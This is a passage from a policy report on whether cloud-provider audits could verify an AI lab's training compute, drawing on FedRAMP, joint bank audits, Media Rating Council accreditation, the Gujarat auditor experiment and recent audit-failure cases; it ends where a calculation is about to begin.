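How much a second check helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If two checks each miss a particular fault 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. But if both use the same incomplete list, both will miss any account that isn't on it, and the second check adds nothing. FedRAMP's rule for Class C requires two methods but doesn't require them to use different data.

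The assessor's work has changed as well. *Independent Verification and Validation* distinguishes verification from validation. To verify a measure, assessors confirm that the provider has done what it documented, such as installing a firewall. To validate it, they confirm that it works, for instance by looking at the traffic the firewall blocks. They must examine the technology itself, including the underlying code where appropriate, and must not rely on documents and screenshots. FedRAMP also advises them to use complete sets of automated results where these answer the question, and to sample only where a full review is impossible or would add little.

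On the other hand, the assessor has less say in the outcome. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, when FedRAMP itself makes the decision, as it does under 20x, assessors write no separate plan or report and make no overall recommendation. They give their findings to the provider, which puts them in its own record, and then check that the provider has not changed their meaning. They must also explain their work to FedRAMP. A SOC 2 auditor, by contrast, gives an overall opinion. FedRAMP traces the assessor's reduced role to the 2022 law, which made the program responsible for assessing services and allowed it to use independent firms for help (*Updating to 2026 Rules*).

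In the November version of its entry requirements, FedRAMP (2026) accepts a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report as the independent assessment only for Class A. Even then, the provider must follow additional rules and address seven key security indicators, and FedRAMP warns that writing "see SOC 2 report" is not very helpful. For Classes B, C and D, a recognized assessor must examine the service under FedRAMP's own rules.

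20x has little track record yet at the scale of H. The first full Class C certification went to Perplexity, an AI search company, around the start of November 2026. The other products that Will names, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government, are also applications, not data centers full of rented machines. Nearly 100 more products had started the process. Reviewing them could take time. In the first pilot, in 2025, providers submitted 26 complete packages and FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

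### What a compute scheme could copy

The most useful part of FedRAMP to copy would be its common criteria. If each provider chose its own definition of a "used" chip-hour, B could not compare H's compute statement with one from another provider, and H could choose the definition that suited A. The labs could agree on one definition and require every provider to use it, though they would still need a way to compare different kinds of chips.

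Reuse would also save much work. Suppose five labs rent from the same three providers. If every lab sent its own auditor to check each of its four rivals at each provider, they would need 60 audits. With common criteria, one audit at each provider, or three in total, could support compute statements about all five labs. B would still decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough, as each federal agency does.

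A yearly report would be too slow for B, since A's 90-day rental could begin and end long before the report appeared. H could instead report every quarter and announce changes to its meters or billing software in advance, as FedRAMP providers do for major changes to their services. Automated checks could compare A's bills with separate records of the chips assigned to A. FedRAMP's experience suggests that the auditor would need to verify where those records come from, not just count the checks.

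A list of open weaknesses would also help, but B might have to be stricter than an agency. Suppose H admits that it cannot match 2 percent of its chip-hours to any customer. H's 500,000 chips provide 1.08 billion chip-hours over 90 days, so 21.6 million would be unmatched. A's known rental, at 40 percent of peak performance, comes to about 0.9 × 10^26 operations. If A had secretly used all the unmatched chip-hours at the same efficiency, it could have performed another 0.3 × 10^26 and exceeded the limit, so B could not tell whether A had stayed within it.

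### What depends on a government buyer

H accepts FedRAMP's demands because it wants to sell to the government, and the White House budget office requires agencies to use the program. The government's power over H still has limits, since nine agencies told GAO that they were using services without FedRAMP authorization. B has much less power than the government, because it can't make H report on A even by taking its business away.

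The labs could have more influence together. They spend enough on cloud computing that they could make compute statements a condition of their next contracts. Adding that condition to existing contracts would be harder, because the labs owe the minimum payments whether or not the provider agrees. A would also have to ask for an audit of its own account. It might do so to get the same evidence about B, but it would probably resist if it planned to cheat.

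Federal agencies also have less to hide from each other than competing AI labs do. Agencies can all see which other agencies use a service and which vulnerabilities the provider has accepted. Lab A would not want lab B to know about weaknesses in the systems that hold A's models. The labs could share an audit's conclusions, but would have to keep much of the evidence from each other.

They would also need an office like FedRAMP to maintain the criteria, recognize assessors and settle disputes. Without one, the reduced role that 20x gives to assessors would be a poor model, because B would have to interpret technical findings that it might not be allowed to see in full. B would therefore need the auditor to state an overall opinion, as in a SOC 2 report.

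Revocation would also work differently. Agencies can move their data elsewhere when a provider loses its FedRAMP certification, but B could not move A's training runs to another provider if H lost its approval in a compute scheme. A could keep renting from H, and B would stop receiving statements about A's use. The labs' agreement would therefore also need to penalize A, for example by counting all the capacity A rents from an unapproved provider as used for training at full speed.

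## Have competitors shared an audit of a common supplier before?

Under FedRAMP, one large buyer writes the rules, whereas competing AI labs would have to agree on theirs. Companies in two other industries have done something similar. European banks and insurers jointly audit the cloud providers they share. In American advertising, the companies that buy and sell ads jointly oversee audits of the audience figures that determine ad prices. Both groups have far more say in the audit than the readers of a SOC 2 report.

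### How European banks audit a cloud provider together

A bank that moves its systems to a large cloud provider is still responsible for them, so European regulators expect it to be able to inspect the provider. If every bank sent its own inspectors, the provider would answer the same questions many times. In June 2017, Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) so that financial companies could inspect providers together. The group tried the idea on AWS later that year and then chose Microsoft's Azure for its first full audit.

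In *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)*, Deutsche Börse executives Girg and Bahnemann (2018) used invented numbers to illustrate how a joint audit could reduce a provider's work. In their example, auditing a provider for one bank takes 100 units of the provider's effort, of which 80 go to questions that two banks share and 20 to that bank's particular needs. Separate audits for the two banks would take 200 units, but a joint audit would take only 80 + 20 + 20, or 120. On the same assumptions, a joint audit for ten banks would take 280 units instead of 1,000. The example shows why a provider might prefer one large audit to many small ones.

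*Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) reports that the group had 39 members when it audited Google Cloud in 2020. Two years later, AWS counted more than 50.

To take part in an audit, a company must be a regulated financial institution, already be the provider's customer, and have a contract that gives it an unrestricted right to audit the provider. The group relies entirely on these individual rights, and the provider confirms that each participant has one before the work begins.

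Each participant supplies at least one auditor and one legal contact, and pays its own costs. Under the 2018 rules, the group does not hire an outside firm for everyone, but a member may bring in outside auditors if it directs their work itself. The audit team therefore consists mostly of employees of different financial companies, some of which compete for the same customers.

These employees normally could not share what they learn about the provider, because each company has promised to keep it confidential. The provider signs waivers that let the participants in a particular audit share information with each other. The participants also sign two agreements among themselves, one on how the group works in general and one on the scope and staffing of that audit. Members who don't take part in an audit may discuss its methods but may not see its findings about the provider.

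### What the auditors see and who learns the results

The team decides which risks are most serious, writes an audit plan and sends the provider a first request for documents. It examines the provider's side of the service, including the buildings, hardware, staff and the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Each bank remains responsible for checking how it has set up its own account.

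The group audits against the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security controls from the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance. In the 2023 audit of AWS, the team chose particular services, such as EC2, and regions, such as Frankfurt. It inspected samples of evidence through a secure website, questioned AWS specialists and visited Amazon's offices in Arlington, Virginia. The 2024 audit ran from February to December, and AWS reported that all the fieldwork took place on site, at one location in Europe and one in North America. That year's subjects included how AWS controls its most powerful user accounts and manages changes to its systems.

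The 2020 audit of Google Cloud was entirely remote because of the pandemic. An audit manager at Commerzbank, a German bank, said that Google had still shown the team its live systems. A reader of a SOC 2 report would not see live systems.

The participants share all their detailed plans, evidence and reports with each other. They write up their factual observations, and the provider checks these for mistakes before the participants send it the final report. Each participant decides for itself how much an observation matters. For example, a slow recovery from power failures might be unacceptable to a bank that runs its payments on the service, but tolerable to an insurer that only stores old records there. Only the participants and their regulators may see the results.

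AWS announced in March 2026 that 36 German insurers, which together collect more than 63 percent of the country's insurance premiums, had completed a second joint audit of its services. The insurers hired one outside firm, DCSO, to do the work for all of them, and two of their representatives sat in on the interviews for the first time. The insurers considered the audit efficient but said that planning and coordinating it had still taken substantial effort. Before the EU passed its current law, the Association of German Banks had made the same complaint about pooled audits and recommended that banks be allowed to use a single central auditor.

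### What EU law says about pooled audits

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial companies manage their dependence on technology suppliers. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial company "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The company can appoint someone else to use these rights, and its regulator has them too. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the company and the supplier may agree on a different form of assurance.

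The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) later added more detailed rules. Customers of the same provider may pool their audits where appropriate, and either do the work themselves or appoint a third party. A customer may also use certifications and audit reports that the provider supplies, such as a SOC 2 report, but it may not rely on them alone "over time". To use them at all, the customer must be satisfied with the provider's audit plan and check that the reports cover the systems it considers important. It must also have the right to request changes to the reports' scope and to carry out its own audits.

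A financial company is still responsible for its own decisions when it joins a shared audit. In July 2025, someone asked the European supervisors whether a regular joint audit by one appointed firm could make individual audits unnecessary. EIOPA's *DORA 252*, the answer from the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, confirmed that companies may pool their audits this way. But each company's management is still responsible for approving the auditor, scope, methods and frequency. Each company must also keep the right to conduct its own audit if it thinks that would be more appropriate, so the others cannot force it to accept a joint audit it considers too weak.

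The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the eurozone, also favors joint audits. The law firm Jones Day's summary of the ECB's nonbinding advice, *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025), describes groups of banks auditing together and taking turns leading the audits. The ECB's *Guide on outsourcing cloud services to cloud service providers* (2025) adds that a provider's own monitoring tools may not be enough for critical functions and banks should use independent tools alongside them.

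### What the labs could copy from the banks

Unlike the readers of a SOC 2 report, participants in a CCAG audit choose what to examine, see the evidence and can ask follow-up questions. They also have some protection against a colleague who is careless or too friendly with the provider, since the rest of the team can look at the same records.

A right to inspect doesn't guarantee that the provider will cooperate. ECIIA, the confederation of Europe's internal auditing institutes, complained in its *Template for comments*, sent to the ECB in 2024, that cloud providers do not always supply the necessary information, even when the contract includes audit rights. The CCAG team that audited AWS in 2022 thanked the company's compliance staff for exerting "constant pressure for the timely delivery of information", which suggests that other parts of AWS were slow to respond.

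Outsiders also have difficulty judging how much these audits have achieved, because the results are confidential and most of the public accounts come from AWS and Google, which use them to attract customers. These accounts are good evidence that competitors can organize a joint audit every year, but weak evidence about how many problems the auditors found or whether the providers fixed them.

The banks' task is easier than B's in an important way. They are auditing a service they all buy and want to be secure, and no bank is trying to find out what another bank does in the cloud. B's own contract might let it inspect how H protects B's data, but would not entitle it to read A's account. DORA's exception for the rights of other clients exists for conflicts of this kind.

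Rival labs also could not safely share all the evidence, not least because A's employees would learn which records the auditors check and which they ignore. The labs would do better to copy the German insurers and have one outside firm handle the evidence, but keep lab employees out of the interviews. The labs could still decide together what the firm should examine, as the banks do.

### How the Media Rating Council works

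The Media Rating Council (MRC) is a closer precedent for B's problem than the CCAG. It oversees audits of numbers, while the CCAG audits controls, and its members have opposing interests in those numbers.

Advertisers pay more for a larger audience, so a company that sells ads benefits if the audience figures are too high. In the early 1960s, hearings in the US Congress exposed serious weaknesses in broadcast ratings, and the industry responded by founding the organization that became the Media Rating Council (MRC). Its members include broadcasters, online publishers, advertisers and advertising agencies.

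The MRC has general standards for how measurement companies collect, process and disclose their data. For online advertising, it has also worked with other industry groups to develop detailed definitions, and invited public comment on drafts. For example, an ordinary display ad counts as "viewable" if at least half of its pixels are on the screen for at least one continuous second, or two seconds for a video ad. A platform can't use an easier test to get its viewable ads accredited.

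Accreditation is voluntary. A company that applies discloses its methods, and an independent accounting firm audits it against the MRC's standards. The company pays for the audit, as H pays for its SOC 2 report, but the MRC decides what the audit must cover. Members' dues support the MRC itself.

The detailed audit report is confidential. A committee of MRC members who work with that kind of data reads it, discusses the problems with the company and recommends a decision to the MRC's board. The board can grant accreditation, refuse it, or suspend or withdraw it later. A company must go through further audits to stay accredited. The public learns which products and figures the MRC has accredited. The MRC has accredited some of the advertising figures that Google and Meta produce, and each accreditation applies only to the figures it names.

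Nielsen, the main supplier of American television ratings, lost its MRC accreditation for national ratings in September 2021 and regained it in 2023. During the pandemic, its staff had largely stopped visiting the homes whose viewing it measured, so some faulty equipment went unrepaired. Television networks complained that Nielsen was missing viewers, and the MRC concluded that in February 2021 it had understated viewing by adults aged 18 to 49 by roughly 2 to 6 percent. During the suspension, networks and advertisers mostly went on using Nielsen's ratings to set prices because they had no established alternative.

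### How Facebook overstated its viewing times

In 2016, Facebook, now part of Meta, admitted that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, when it should have divided by the number who started a video.

Suppose 100 people start a video. Forty leave after one second and the other 60 watch for ten seconds, for a total of 640 seconds. The correct average is 640 divided by 100, or 6.4 seconds. Facebook's method would divide 640 by 60 and give about 10.7 seconds, which is 67 percent too high. Facebook told one large advertising company that the real error was probably between 60 and 80 percent.

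Facebook corrected the calculation and, after finding errors in several other figures, agreed in 2017 to an MRC audit. The MRC later accredited Facebook's counts of ads served. Advertisers also sued, alleging that Facebook had known about the viewing-time error for more than a year before disclosing it. Facebook denied this and settled the case in 2019 for $40 million.

The MRC did not catch this error, because no MRC audit covered the figure. Under a voluntary scheme, a platform can publish an audited number next to an unaudited one, and a hurried reader may trust both. B would face the same risk if H's auditor checked the number of chips A rented but not H's estimate of how many operations those chips performed.

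When the MRC audits a figure, advertisers gain more than they would from a report the platform commissioned on its own. They help write the definitions, some of them read the auditor's detailed findings, and they can vote against accreditation. Because the committee includes both buyers and sellers, it is harder for it to excuse an error that favors one side. A committee with members from several labs could have the same advantage in setting the criteria for compute statements, but it could not safely read detailed findings about A.

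That is partly because advertising figures describe the platform's own product. Facebook wants advertisers to know how many people see their ads, and it applies for accreditation to make the numbers more persuasive. A compute statement would describe A's private work, which A has no such reason to publicize.

Advertisers and broadcasters also have other evidence to check the figures against. An advertiser can compare a platform's figures with its own sales or pay another company to measure some of the ads. When Nielsen undercounted viewers, the networks became suspicious because they had other viewing data. B has no comparable data about A's training runs, so the auditor would have to look for missing accounts without waiting for a complaint.

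## How reliable have these audits been?

All these arrangements depend on auditors testing the evidence properly and reporting what they find. To measure how often they do, someone has to repeat their work and compare the results, which rarely happens. Four economists did this for two years with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment is the strongest evidence on what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

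### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a system that Gujarat introduced in 1996. Plants with a high potential to pollute must hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, as H does for a SOC 2 report.

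Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these seemingly strict rules, the researchers inferred from the prices that auditors were often skipping measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000.

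The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
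- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

If each of an auditor's plants had a separate 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, an auditor with ten plants would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of at least one repeat visit.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the ordinary system. The auditors there did not expect this, and their pay did not depend on the results. For suspended particles, auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously, with 73 percent of them between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the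 colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, which is less likely to attract attention.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limit, when the true share was about 56 percent. This means about 29 percent of all readings were false passes. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the new system.

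Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the ordinary system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely polluted plants under the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

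The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they thought some parts would not work alone. For example, repeat measurements would help less if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus started for everyone in the new system at once, so the researchers could not rule out that other changes at that time caused the jump.

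The Gujarat experiment shows that certification and limits on repeat business may not be enough to keep auditors honest when their clients can replace them. The rates it found may not apply to cloud audits, because a firm like Ernst & Young has a much more valuable reputation to lose than a small local auditor that charges less than the work costs. The experiment also had no group of plants without audits, so it does not show that ordinary audits are useless.

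### Inspections of financial audits

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit regulator that Congress established, inspects selected financial audits of public companies. It reports a "Part I.A deficiency" when an auditor signed an opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it.

According to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, inspectors reviewed parts of 780 company audits in 2025. The rate of Part I.A deficiencies varied widely by type of firm:

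| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

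Ernst & Young, which audits controls at both AWS and Google Cloud, improved the most among the Big Four. Its deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The firm credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

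Some of this improvement may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) put the odds that chance alone explains Ernst & Young's latest improvement at 1 in 6,000. The recent trend for the Big Four pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent in 2025, about twice the published figure. The post's author suspects that the PCAOB's board or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, removed findings inspectors had proposed. Under President Trump, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The author admits this is speculation, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. In October, the PCAOB's chairman said the organization was still trying to explain the improvement.

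The earlier progress is harder to attribute to these changes. In March 2025, the PCAOB had already reported that the overall rate fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2024, which later became 38 percent. But the improvement is not worldwide. In an international survey of audit regulators, findings rose slightly in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

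A deficiency also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit industry, counted 312 inspected audits at the six largest US firms. Thirteen percent were deficient, but only one audit led to a restatement, a correction to published accounts. The center's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that inspected audits may not represent all of a firm's work. The PCAOB chooses most of them because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are across all audits.

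None of these figures measures the quality of SOC 2 reports. The PCAOB oversees audits of public companies and of securities brokers and dealers (PCAOB, 2026). Checking a bank's loans requires different skills and evidence from checking who can log in to H's servers. The PCAOB also inspects examinations, the broad type of engagement that includes SOC 2, but only at brokers and dealers. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Annual Report on Interim Inspections of Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) notes that the largest audit firms improved at these examinations in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that audits of brokers' accounts remained poor, with deficiencies in 66 percent of those inspected.

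Comparable figures for SOC 2 may not exist. If B reads a clean SOC 2 report on H, it probably can't find out how often a second auditor would decide that such reports rest on inadequate evidence. Recent cases involving cloud services and their auditors can show how audits go wrong, but not how often.

### Tests that may never have happened

Delve is a startup that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other security certifications. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of faking them. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence and wrote the conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without real checks.

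Delve disputes the accusations. It attributed the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, have announced they are moving to competitors.

Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from another compliance vendor, describes a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports and alleges that the drafts contained conclusions written in advance. Even if true, this would not prove that the auditors failed to do their job, because a template might contain "no exceptions noted" as default text, which an honest auditor would change after finding a problem. An investigator would need records of the auditors' tests to know whether they did their job. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, found the allegations specific enough to take seriously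 but had not verified them.

According to the Captain Compliance post, customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a SOC 2 Type 2 report. In Gujarat, a price below the cost of the measurements was a good reason to suspect that auditors were skipping them. A low price is a weaker sign of skipped work here because software can collect some of the audit evidence automatically.

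H would probably hire a much larger audit firm, but B could still have trouble telling whether the audit was careful, because an auditor that ran no tests could also report finding no exceptions. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), companies that relied on flawed certifications may also be liable for the consequences. If B relied on a false statement about A, for instance, it would be harmed by holding back its own training.

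### Evidence that providers withhold

An honest auditor can also reach the wrong conclusion if the provider hides evidence. In December 2025, a federal grand jury indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor for major government fraud, wire fraud and obstructing federal audits. The Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) alleges that she misled federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform from March 2020 until at least November 2021. The platform's users included the US Army.

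Prosecutors accuse a former senior manager at a federal contractor of hiding a cloud platform's defects from outside assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the system's true condition during demonstrations, according to ProPublica. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identified the employer as Accenture Federal Services. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the manager was responsible for overseeing security assessments. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government.

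If the accusations are true, the assessors watched a demonstration that the company's staff had arranged to deceive them. H's staff could do something similar with a compute statement by showing the auditor a billing system that works perfectly for A's main account and not mentioning another account. To find that other account, the auditor would need a complete list of H's chips and the customers who used them, from a source that the billing staff did not control.

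A provider can also fail to give an auditor enough evidence without anyone lying. In 2020, FedRAMP began its review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. According to ProPublica, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft objected that this was too difficult for the whole product, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted.

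FedRAMP spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions. In October 2023, it ended the review because it still did not have the diagrams. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

Microsoft's assessors apparently had the same difficulty. A former reviewer said the two firms Microsoft hired, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. FedRAMP encouraged assessors to pass on concerns they did not want to raise with their clients or put in official reports. This helped FedRAMP learn about problems, but it also meant an official report could be more favorable than the assessor's real opinion.

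Kratos and Microsoft give a different account. Kratos stands by its official recommendation of GCC High and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. Kratos also said Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Coalfire asked for written questions, then declined to answer them. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for drawing the diagrams. In a post on its site, Microsoft described repeated exchanges as normal for a large and changing cloud service. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said assessors should put problems in their formal findings.

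Microsoft's point about standards is reasonable, because a provider can't know what evidence an auditor will accept if the auditor hasn't specified it. The labs could avoid such a dispute by agreeing in advance on what H must supply, for example a record of every account linked to A and the chips assigned to it. If H didn't supply it, the auditor would have to decline to give an opinion, since a private warning to someone else would not help B.

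### Pressure to approve

GCC High eventually received FedRAMP's approval, and the reasons had little to do with the missing evidence. The Justice Department had approved the product in early 2020 and begun using it. Other agencies and military contractors followed while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. In December 2023, after FedRAMP had ended the review, the Justice Department's chief information officer met with FedRAMP and took Microsoft's side. (She joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says that her hiring had no connection with the decisions about GCC High.)

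FedRAMP's new director restarted the review in 2024 with another team. The team got through only two of the product's many services, email and Microsoft Teams. It found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and was not confident that it could assess the system's security. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had never received this feedback.

The team also noted that a refusal would affect several agencies that already used GCC High. FedRAMP approved the product on December 26, 2024, on condition that the government continued its oversight. A cover report warned agencies about the defects and unknown risks. Microsoft says it has met the conditions since then.

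The dispute was about whether reviewers had seen enough to judge GCC High. ProPublica did not report that attackers had broken into it, but an incomplete review can still miss facts that matter to customers. Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain government systems, including GCC High, although the Justice Department did not want non-US citizens doing such work. The security plan Microsoft gave the department for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers. The company says it told department officials about them before 2020. Microsoft also told ProPublica that it had disclosed to FedRAMP how it supervised such engineers for GCC, a cheaper government product, but it would not share the documents.

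FedRAMP might find it even harder to resist a large provider now. ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. The General Services Administration told ProPublica that the program's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risks, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. But agencies often lack the staff to review services thoroughly themselves.

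B might face similar pressure. If several labs had based an agreement on H's compute statements, a failed audit could threaten the agreement, so the labs might prefer to accept a weak report. They could reduce this pressure by deciding before the first audit what would happen after a failed one.

### A weakness outside the audit's scope

In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email. They reached the accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Accused of Cascade of Errors in 2013 [sic] Chinese Outlook Attack* (2024). They also got into Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), which FedRAMP, the US government's security authorization program for cloud services, had already approved.

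The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government and industry experts, investigated the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack and concluded that it "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate.

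According to the board, the hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for its consumer accounts. Software uses such a key to confirm that a person has signed in properly. A separate flaw let the hackers use the key to get into business and government mailboxes as well. The State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

It is unclear whether any auditor had examined this key. An auditor who looked only at the government email service could have found every control there working and still missed an old key from the consumer business. The 2023 case is therefore stronger evidence that narrow audits are limited than that the auditing was bad. Even a broad audit can miss weaknesses that nobody knows about.

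A compute audit could have the same problem. Suppose H rents chips to A through its main cloud service but also gives A access to other chips through a joint research project with separate records. Even a perfect audit of the main service would miss the research project. The audit's scope would need to include every way A could use H's chips, including ones that don't produce a bill.

### How audits can still help

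Journalists and prosecutors look for failures, and few people write about audits that found a problem the provider then fixed. Even the GCC High review was somewhat useful, because FedRAMP's reviewers discovered how little they knew and warned agencies.

Audits can also change behavior before anyone looks at the results. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution when they faced more accurate audits. Audit firms may respond to inspection in the same way, since they have a clear reason to improve when a regulator publishes their results. At BDO, one of the six largest US firms, inspectors found deficiencies in 86 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 34 percent in 2025. The Center for Audit Quality presented the latest results as progress on problems that inspections had highlighted, but it has an interest in saying so, and doubts about the Big Four's 2025 figures make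 the size of the effect uncertain.

Prosecution is another deterrent. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* treats the Accenture case as a sign that the Justice Department will go beyond civil claims and bring criminal charges against individuals. A manager at H who could be personally punished for signing a false compute statement would have more reason to refuse. It is unclear whether such a law would apply to a private statement to B, because the Accenture case involved claims to the government.

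Public investigations can lead to improvements too. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, board member Joyce (2024) wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its security. That effort followed a serious breach, so it is weak evidence of what routine audits achieve.

An audit can be useful to B even if it misses some violations, but its value depends heavily on how many it misses. The Gujarat figures allow a rough estimate. Under the ordinary system, about 44 percent of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors falsely passed 29 percent of all readings. If they never failed a reading that should have passed, they missed 29 out of every 44 violations, or about 65 percent. By the same calculation, auditors under the new system missed about 14 percent of violations.

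Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A exceeded the limit, and that A would always get a clean report if it had complied. If an auditor who misses 65 percent of violations gives A a clean report, the chance that A exceeded the limit is 0.2 × 0.65 / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8), or about 14 percent, so B would have learned very little. With an auditor who misses 14 percent, the chance would be about 3 percent.

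## Can a cloud provider measure a customer's training compute?

Even a perfect auditor can only confirm a figure that the cloud provider can produce. The provider can easily calculate the most computing a customer could have done on the chips it rented, and it can estimate how much the customer actually did. It has much more trouble finding out what the computing was for.

### What the provider can see

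*Governing Through the Cloud* is still the main analysis of this question. Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024. They divided the problem in two. Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's jobs consumed, and workload classification means working out what kind of jobs they were. H has several kinds of records that could help with both:

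| H's record | What it can show about A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and chip assignments | How many chips A had, of what type and for how long | Includes idle chips |
| Network layout and traffic between machines | Which chips could have worked on the same job, and which probably did | A can change the traffic, at some cost in speed |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether machines elsewhere took part, or many users received answers | Doesn't show what the data contains |
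| Counters on the chips | How many instructions the chips carried out | Only some providers collect such readings, and H may need the chip maker's software |
| Power consumption | Whether the chips were busy | Doesn't rise in proportion to the work done |

Inspecting a customer's code and data would settle most questions about its training compute, but providers promise not to access either without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster running or comply with the law.

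Some features of the AI business make it easier for a cloud provider to measure a customer's training compute. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out that customers usually don't share AI chips, so the provider rarely has to divide one chip's readings between customers. They also noted that anyone who wanted more than 512 chips at that time usually had to negotiate with the provider. The provider's staff would know about a cluster of 30,000 chips, although they might not know who was behind the company that rented it.

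### From chip-hours to operations

The basic calculation is short:

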